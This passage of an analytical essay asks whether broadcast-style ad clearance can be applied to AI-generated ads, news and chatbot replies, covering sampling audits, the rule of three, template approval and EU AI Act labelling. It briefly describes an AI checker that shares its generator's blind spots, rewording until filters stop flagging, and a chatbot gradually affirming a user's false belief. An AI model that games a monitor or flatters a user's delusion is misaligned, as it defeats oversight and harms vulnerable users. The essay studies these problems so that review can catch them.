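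Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge tended to make the same errors, and more expensive versions did too. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, unwritten conventions that neither judge knew, or disagreement among the human raters. If the cause was disagreement among the raters, some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

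All three studies compared models that were answering or judging, and none tested an ad generator against a checker, so the size of the effect in advertising is unknown. The effect would be hard to notice, though. Suppose the million ads still contain 10,000 breaches, but the checker now catches only half. The number it misses rises from 500 to 5,000, while the number of real breaches that reach the review staff falls from 9,500 to 5,000, which would make it look to them as though the ads had improved.

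Advertisers could cause the same problem even if the models weren't similar. An advertiser who revises an ad until iClear stops flagging it may have fixed the breach, or may just have found wording that the software doesn't detect as one.

### Random checks of what the software passed

A platform can estimate how much its software misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged ads. In the original example, about one unflagged ad in 1,900 breaks the code, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about five breaches. If the checker shares the generator's blind spots and catches only half the breaches, a sample of that size would contain about 53. Reading the sample at the ARPP's rate would take four or five people on top of the 27.

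Even a sample of 1,000 ads, about half a year's work for one person, would give a useful warning. It would probably contain no breaches in the first case and about five in the second. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but finding five breaches would be very strong evidence that the software was not catching 95% of breaches.

To find out whether shared blind spots were the cause, the platform would have to know which generator had made each ad. It could then compare how often the checker missed breaches in ads from related models and in other ads. If most of the missed breaches involved pictures that implied something the text did not say, the platform could send all ads of that kind to human reviewers until the software improved.

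The sample has to be random, or at least give every ad a known chance of selection. Oversampling ads that the software rated slightly suspicious would find more breaches per hour of reading, and the platform could correct for this when calculating the overall rate. But the software won't flag a breach in its blind spot as even slightly suspicious, so a good part of the sample should come from the ads it rated most likely to comply.

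People also need to do at least some of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* uses a language model to label the sampled items, which makes large samples affordable. The operators compare its labels with the majority label from three people, and repeat the tests on new cases to check whether accuracy has changed. Without those comparisons, a model could miss the same breaches when labelling the sample that it missed on first review.

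Human readers can easily miss breaches in such a sample because they are so rare, perhaps five in 10,000 ads. If readers miss 30% of them, they will find three or four. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue, without marking which ads the software had flagged, would keep readers from assuming that the sampled ads were safe. The platform could also plant known breaches to measure how many the readers miss, and adjust its estimate accordingly.

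## Does the comparison hold? Testing it premise by premise

The argument for reviewing AI output the way broadcasters review commercials has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Clearance keeps serious breaches rare at a modest cost.
2. It does so through identifiable features, such as written rules and a broadcaster that answers for mistakes.
3. Review of AI output can have the same features.
4. Therefore, review of AI output can keep serious breaches rare at a modest cost.

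The strength of the comparison depends on what the AI has made. It is fairly strong for a television commercial and weak for a chatbot's replies.

### Are serious breaches rare, and is clearance cheap?

Between 0.2% and 4% of approved television ads probably break the code, far more than upheld rulings suggest. Even that level of compliance may not be entirely due to clearance, since uncleared alcohol ads complied about as often in the ASA's surveys.

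The premise partly holds because it is limited to "serious" breaches. If Clearcast often approved shocking or insulting material, complaints would show it. The premise is therefore fairly safe for breaches that are obvious to viewers, but much less safe for false claims, which viewers seldom detect and can do as much harm.

Whether the cost of review is modest depends on what the item is worth. The ARPP spends about €84 per item, which is roughly a seventh of what ITV's first AI-made commercials cost to produce and a tiny part of a campaign's cost once airtime is included. For a product description that software writes for almost nothing, €84 would be nearly the whole cost. A company could therefore match the ARPP's cost per item and still find reviewing AI output far too expensive.

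### Which features do the work?

Six features probably help clearance work. The people who submit ads are few and known. Each ad is fixed, so the public sees the same film that the reviewer approved. Reviewers apply written rules and can look up precedents. Advertisers can get advice before they spend money on filming. A broadcaster is liable for what it shows, and an independent body checks some of the results afterwards.

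These features may matter less than they seem to, because established television advertisers might behave well without them. The best evidence is for specific written rules and comes from the Federal Trade Commission's list of impossible weight-loss claims, though other causes may have contributed in that case. Nobody has measured the separate effect of liability or of a later independent check.

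A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that this gap doesn't matter if an AI company can copy all six features, since it should then get the benefit whichever of them is responsible. But if the company can copy only three or four, the missing ones may be the ones that kept breaches rare.

### Four kinds of AI output

| Feature | AI-made TV ad | AI-written news article | Ads varied for each viewer | Chatbot's live replies |
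|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, known submitters | Mostly, but newcomers may multiply | Yes, inside a newsroom | Yes | No, any user can prompt one |
| Fixed item | Yes | Until AI rewrites it | Only the parts | No |
| Written rules with precedents | Yes | Yes, but they don't settle facts | Yes, for single ads | Company policy, few public precedents |
| Early advice | Yes, on the script | Yes, from an editor | Yes, on the template | Only on the system as a whole |
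| Someone liable | Broadcaster | Publisher | Advertiser | Less settled |
| Independent check afterwards | Yes | Partly | Weak | Very weak |

An AI-made television ad has nearly everything an ordinary one has. The main weakness is the submitter. A small firm that has never advertised on television may not know that it needs evidence for its claims, and a generator working from the firm's website could turn a vague boast into a specific promise that nobody at the firm has checked. Clearcast can deal with this by asking for the evidence, as it does now, as long as the number of such firms doesn't overwhelm its staff.

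A news article is harder to review because the reviewer can't determine from the rules whether it is true. An advertiser has to send Clearcast a dossier and has weeks to argue about it, whereas a news editor may have no dossier and only an hour. A newsroom could copy the dossier requirement by making the AI system attach a source to every factual statement and having an editor read each source. That would have exposed the invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times, but it would slow publication, and a real source can still be wrong.

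The article may also change after the editor has approved it. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, who were more willing to let AI change the form of a story than its meaning but found the boundary hard to maintain in practice. One journalist had used Taylor Swift for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones to present research on music and recovery from surgery. Leaving out how few patients took part, to make the story shorter, could also look like a change of form, but it isn't harmless in the way that swapping the band is. Yu and colleagues conclude that journalists remain formally responsible for decisions they can't fully see or control.

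Ads that vary for each viewer have no single finished item to approve. Suppose a commercial has 8 possible openings, 10 product claims, 5 offers and 20 endings. Together they make

8 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 8,000 versions.

At the ARPP's average rate, one person would need more than three and a half years to review them all. Reading only the 43 separate parts would take about four days, but it would miss any breach that comes from combining them, such as the contrast between black and white skin in the Sanex ad.

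A useful middle course would be to check every pair of parts in the ads instead of every full combination, as software testers often do with settings. In this example, 200 carefully chosen versions are enough to show every pair together at least once, which is about 20 days' work. This would still miss some breaches that occur only when three particular parts appear together, such as a cartoon opening, a gambling offer and a celebrity ending.

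Complaints are a poor safeguard for this kind of advertising. If a campaign reaches a million people and one in 100,000 of those who see a breach complains, an ordinary commercial containing the breach would draw about ten complaints. If the breach appears in only one of the 8,000 versions, about 125 people see it, and the chance of even one complaint is about one in 800. To find it, the regulator would need access to the versions, or to the template and the rules for combining its parts.

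With a chatbot, almost every feature of clearance is missing. The text doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and the reply goes to that user alone. If a service sent a million replies a day and a reviewer needed 25 seconds for each, the company would need about 1,000 reviewers on duty every day, and users would have to wait for their answers. An advertiser also usually wants the ad to pass, whereas some users try to get a forbidden answer and will reword the question until they succeed.

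The company can use clearance's written rules and hold back replies on a few dangerous subjects. It can also test the chatbot before release, which is closer to reviewing a script than a film. But it would be reviewing how the system tends to behave, and no reviewer would see a particular reply before the user did. So the claim that AI review can have the features of clearance is mostly false for live replies.

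### How EU law already borrows the model

European Union law already gives publishers a reason to review AI-written text before it appears. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a wholly AI-written article can therefore run without a label if a named human signs it off.

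This is weaker than clearance, because a publisher that skips the review may still publish the article with a label. But it uses the same idea, that the public needs less warning about material a responsible person has checked.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and gave businesses more time to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Cobalt stresses that the amendments did not postpone the start of Article 50. The only grace period was for Article 50(2), which requires companies that build AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the output. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI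 Act*.

In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained what counts as human review. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance of the text, at minimum by checking the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, nor is having a second AI system review the article before an editor glances at it. Editorial control requires an editor who can, in practice, approve, alter or reject the text on its substance. Anyone who breaks the labelling rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

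The European Commission also says that the exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. A newspaper that reviews one article and then has AI write five versions for different groups of readers must therefore review or label each version. But a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked for it does not count as published, so the rule on text doesn't cover it. This gives publishers an odd incentive to let each reader generate a private version, because they could then avoid both review and labeling.

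The exception covers only text. Organisations must disclose deepfakes (AI-made pictures, sound or video that could pass for real) even if a responsible editor has approved them. Under the guidelines, an AI-made image that makes a product look better than it really does can be a deepfake, but a cheese ad in which mice argue in human language is not. A French commercial could therefore get a favourable opinion from the ARPP and still need an AI label. This makes sense if the purpose is to tell viewers where a picture came from, because checking a picture doesn't change how it was made.

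*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that tracking the origin of each part of a text isn't feasible when people and AI systems repeatedly revise it. Publishers can more easily say who approved an article than which of its sentences came from a machine, which is a practical reason to focus on responsibility for text rather than authorship.

### What counts as proof of review

A voluntary code of practice sets out how organisations can show that they comply with Article 50. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final version on 10 June. An earlier draft set a much higher standard for evidence of review.

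| Evidence of review | Draft of December 2025 | Final code of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever is responsible | Yes | Yes |
| Overview of review measures and staff | Yes | Yes |
| Date of each review and approval | Yes | No |
| Reference to the approved version | Yes | No |

Under the draft code (European Commission, 2025), an inspector could have picked an article and asked when somebody reviewed it and which version they approved. Clearcast can use a commercial's clock number to answer similar questions. The final code (European Commission, 2026) expressly does not require a record of each review. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures, so they don't have to produce the two remaining items in the table either.

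The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists had asked for looser rules in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), arguing that the records would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. They wanted the authorities to presume that media legally responsible for their content also exercise editorial control. Their concern is reasonable, since a hostile government could demand records to harass a newspaper. A log that went only to an independent press council would have addressed much of this concern while preserving evidence that a review took place.

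Without such evidence, a publisher can claim a review that hardly happened. Publishers have a strong incentive to do so if readers trust labelled articles less. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that media companies in effect claim the exception when they declare under the European Media Freedom Act that they exercise this kind of oversight. It also finds the required standard of review unclear, although the July guidelines partly clarify it. *AI-generated journalism* argues more broadly that Article 50 may do too little to protect news readers from manipulation.

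Outsiders have little chance of catching a false claim. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) describes a planned study of how newsrooms apply the rule, and acknowledges that the study can't establish whether any newsroom complies, because that depends on what happens inside it. An article without a label may be the work of a person, an AI system with a careful editor, or an AI system alone. Anyone may complain to the authorities, but a reader would first have to suspect something was wrong.

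Hidden marks in the text can't show whether an editor read it. Anthropic began marking its Claude models' output on 2 August, but Stan reports that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, perhaps just to correct the grammar.

The overview of staff could still expose the worst cases. Suppose a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and has two editors who each work seven hours. They have 840 minutes in total, or 2.8 minutes per article, which is barely enough to read one and far too little to check its facts. A regulator could do this calculation without asking about any individual article. The calculation would not catch a publisher with plenty of editors who don't bother to check.

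The code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission, and 219 of them had signed the section on labelling. The signatories include several Greek and Lithuanian news sites and seven offices of the advertising group McCann. Their number indicates interest in the code but doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads the articles.

### Approving templates and generators

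A company with too much output to read can review whatever produces it. For simple material, this means approving a template, such as "Fly to [city] from [price]", along with a list of permitted cities and a link to the current fares. One review then covers thousands of ads. The reviewer should see extreme cases, such as the longest city name, which is the most likely to push the small print off the screen, and the lowest fare, which is the most likely to have sold out.

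Where the AI writes freely, the company has to approve the generator, including the model, its instructions and the information it draws on. Reviewers would test it with a wide range of requests, including some designed to provoke breaches, and judge the results against the code. The approval should lapse if any of those components changes, just as a re-edited commercial needs a new clock number. It should also expire after a fixed period, as Radiocentre's approvals do after six months, in case circumstances have changed.

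Reviewing a generator can reveal faults that no single item shows. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an audit of a system that produced 3,500 marketing items a day. The system's descriptions of beauty products differed between demographic groups in how positive their adjectives were and how many benefits they claimed. Each description might have passed on its own, and only a comparison across groups showed the pattern. Reading everything the system wrote would have taken 350 people at ten items a day each, and they could still have missed it. The system had also learned its style from 18 months of old advertising copy, but nobody had recorded whether some types of customer were overrepresented in that copy.

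However, approving a generator is riskier than approving an ad, because the reviewer has seen the ad, but a generator can produce things that didn't come up in any test. The company therefore needs a way to check what the generator does after approval.

### Sorting by risk

Some items are too risky to publish until a person has read them. A company could copy Radiocentre's use of special categories by sending a human reviewer all claims about health, money or safety and anything aimed at children. Choosing items by subject is better than choosing them by budget, as China does for dramas, because AI makes almost everything cheap to produce.

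A made-up example shows how much sorting can help. Suppose 1% of a million ads make claims about health or money. Of those 10,000 ads, 2% break the code, compared with 0.1% of the rest. That gives 200 breaches in the risky group and 990 elsewhere. If each risky breach does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the risky group accounts for

(200 × 50) / (200 × 50 + 990) = 91%

of the total harm. Reviewers who read only that group and catch 70% of its breaches would prevent about 64% of all the harm by reading one ad in a hundred. The result depends heavily on the factor of 50. If all breaches were equally harmful, the same work would prevent only 12%.

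Sorting can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Software might misclassify an ad because its health claim is in a picture. Advertisers who want to avoid review will learn which words trigger it. Reviewers therefore have to check some of the ads that the software didn't send them.

### Random audits and the rule of three

The best way to choose those ads is at random. If reviewers find no breaches in a random sample, a simple formula gives an upper limit for the breach rate in everything the sample came from. Suppose a share p of the items break the code. The chance that n random items include no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

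(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is very close to

p = 3/n.

If a random sample of n items contains no breaches, the company can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random items reviewed, with no breach | Breach rate is probably below | Time for one person at the ARPP's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 7 weeks |
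| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 14 years |

A clean sample of 3,000 supports the same limit whether it comes from a million ads or a billion, so an audit takes no more work as output grows. This is the strongest reason to think that some form of human review can keep up with AI. The number of people affected still grows, though, because a rate just under 0.1% means up to 1,000 bad ads in a million and up to a million in a billion.

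A company can also be well below the 0.1% limit and still be likely to find a breach in its sample. If its true rate is 0.05%, the chance of finding no breaches in 3,000 ads is only 22%. A larger sample can support the same limit while allowing a few breaches. If the company checked 10,000 ads and allowed up to four breaches, it would pass 44% of the time. British television would almost certainly fail the test that allows no breaches in 3,000 ads. If 0.2% of approved commercials break the code, which is the bottom of the likely range, a sample of that size would contain no breaches about once in 400 tries.

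The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they miss 30% of planted breaches, the company must review about 4,300 items without detecting a breach to support the limit of 0.1%.

Each item in the sample must also be drawn independently from all the items. Reviewing 100 ads from each of 30 templates would cover 3,000 ads, but if one template is bad, nearly all its ads may be too, so this would effectively be a sample of 30 templates. A limit on the rate of bad ads overall doesn't apply to each type of ad. To show a rate below 0.1% in each of 20 product categories, a company would need to review 60,000 items and find no bad ones, which would take about 27 people a year.

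### What the whole plan would cost

Suppose the platform with a million ads a year makes them from 2,000 templates, and reviewing a template takes four times as long as reviewing an ordinary ad. Human reviewers read the riskiest 1% of the ads, and the platform audits 3,000 of the others every quarter.

| Task | Workload in ordinary ads | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 2,000 templates | 8,000 | 3.6 |
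| Read 10,000 high-risk ads | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| Audit 3,000 ads each quarter | 12,000 | 5.5 |
| Total | 30,000 | 13.6 |

Fourteen people could do this work, whereas reading everything would take about 455. At €84 per review, it would cost €2.5 million, or €2.50 per published ad. That is arguably modest for an ad that sells holidays, but perhaps not for one that a small shop shows to 200 people.

The plan gives up the main promise of clearance, since nobody would review 978,000 of the million ads at any stage. In that respect it resembles the BBFC's arrangement with Netflix.

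Approving a template or generator instead of each item suits the four kinds of output to different degrees. Template approval works almost perfectly for ads that vary by viewer. Television commercials are still worth reviewing individually, because there are relatively few of them and each reaches many people. Templates also work for routine news such as weather reports and football results. They don't work for other news, because each article makes its own claims, and a generator with an excellent record can still produce an article that accuses the wrong person of a crime. Reviewers can approve a chatbot's generator and audit random samples of its output, but reading private conversations raises a privacy problem.

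### What the plan would miss

An audit of this size would miss extremely rare disasters. To show that fewer than one reply in a million gives instructions for making a dangerous poison, for example, reviewers would have to read three million random replies and find no such instructions. One person would need almost 1,400 years at the ARPP's rate. Testers can look for such replies much more efficiently by trying to provoke them, but failing to provoke one doesn't establish an upper limit on how often they occur.

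Some breaches would get through because nobody recognises them. Reviewers who saw nothing wrong with the Sanex ad could read 3,000 similar ads and report no breaches. Including a few outsiders in each audit would help, as would having the regulator judge part of the same sample without knowing the company's decisions.

An audit of ordinary traffic also reveals little about people who are trying to beat the system. If one user in 100,000 finds a way to make a chatbot produce fraudulent letters, a random sample will probably include none of that user's conversations, even if the letters have many victims. The user may then share the method, making this misuse more common than it was at the last audit.

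Harm can build up over a conversation even if each reply is acceptable. For example, a chatbot might agree a little more each day with a user's false belief that a relative is poisoning them. Reviewers who see one reply at a time would miss this, so they would have to sample whole conversations, which take much longer to read. If they found no bad conversations in a sample of 3,000, they could then estimate an upper limit on the share of all conversations that are bad.

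Finally, the audit finds problems only after the public has seen them. With a quarterly audit, a fault that starts the day after the sample could affect almost 250,000 ads before the next one. Spreading the same 12,000 reviews over the year gives about 33 a day. If an update made 5% of the ads break the code, the first day's sample would have an 82% chance of including a bad ad. By then the platform would have published about 2,700 ads, about 140 of them bad.
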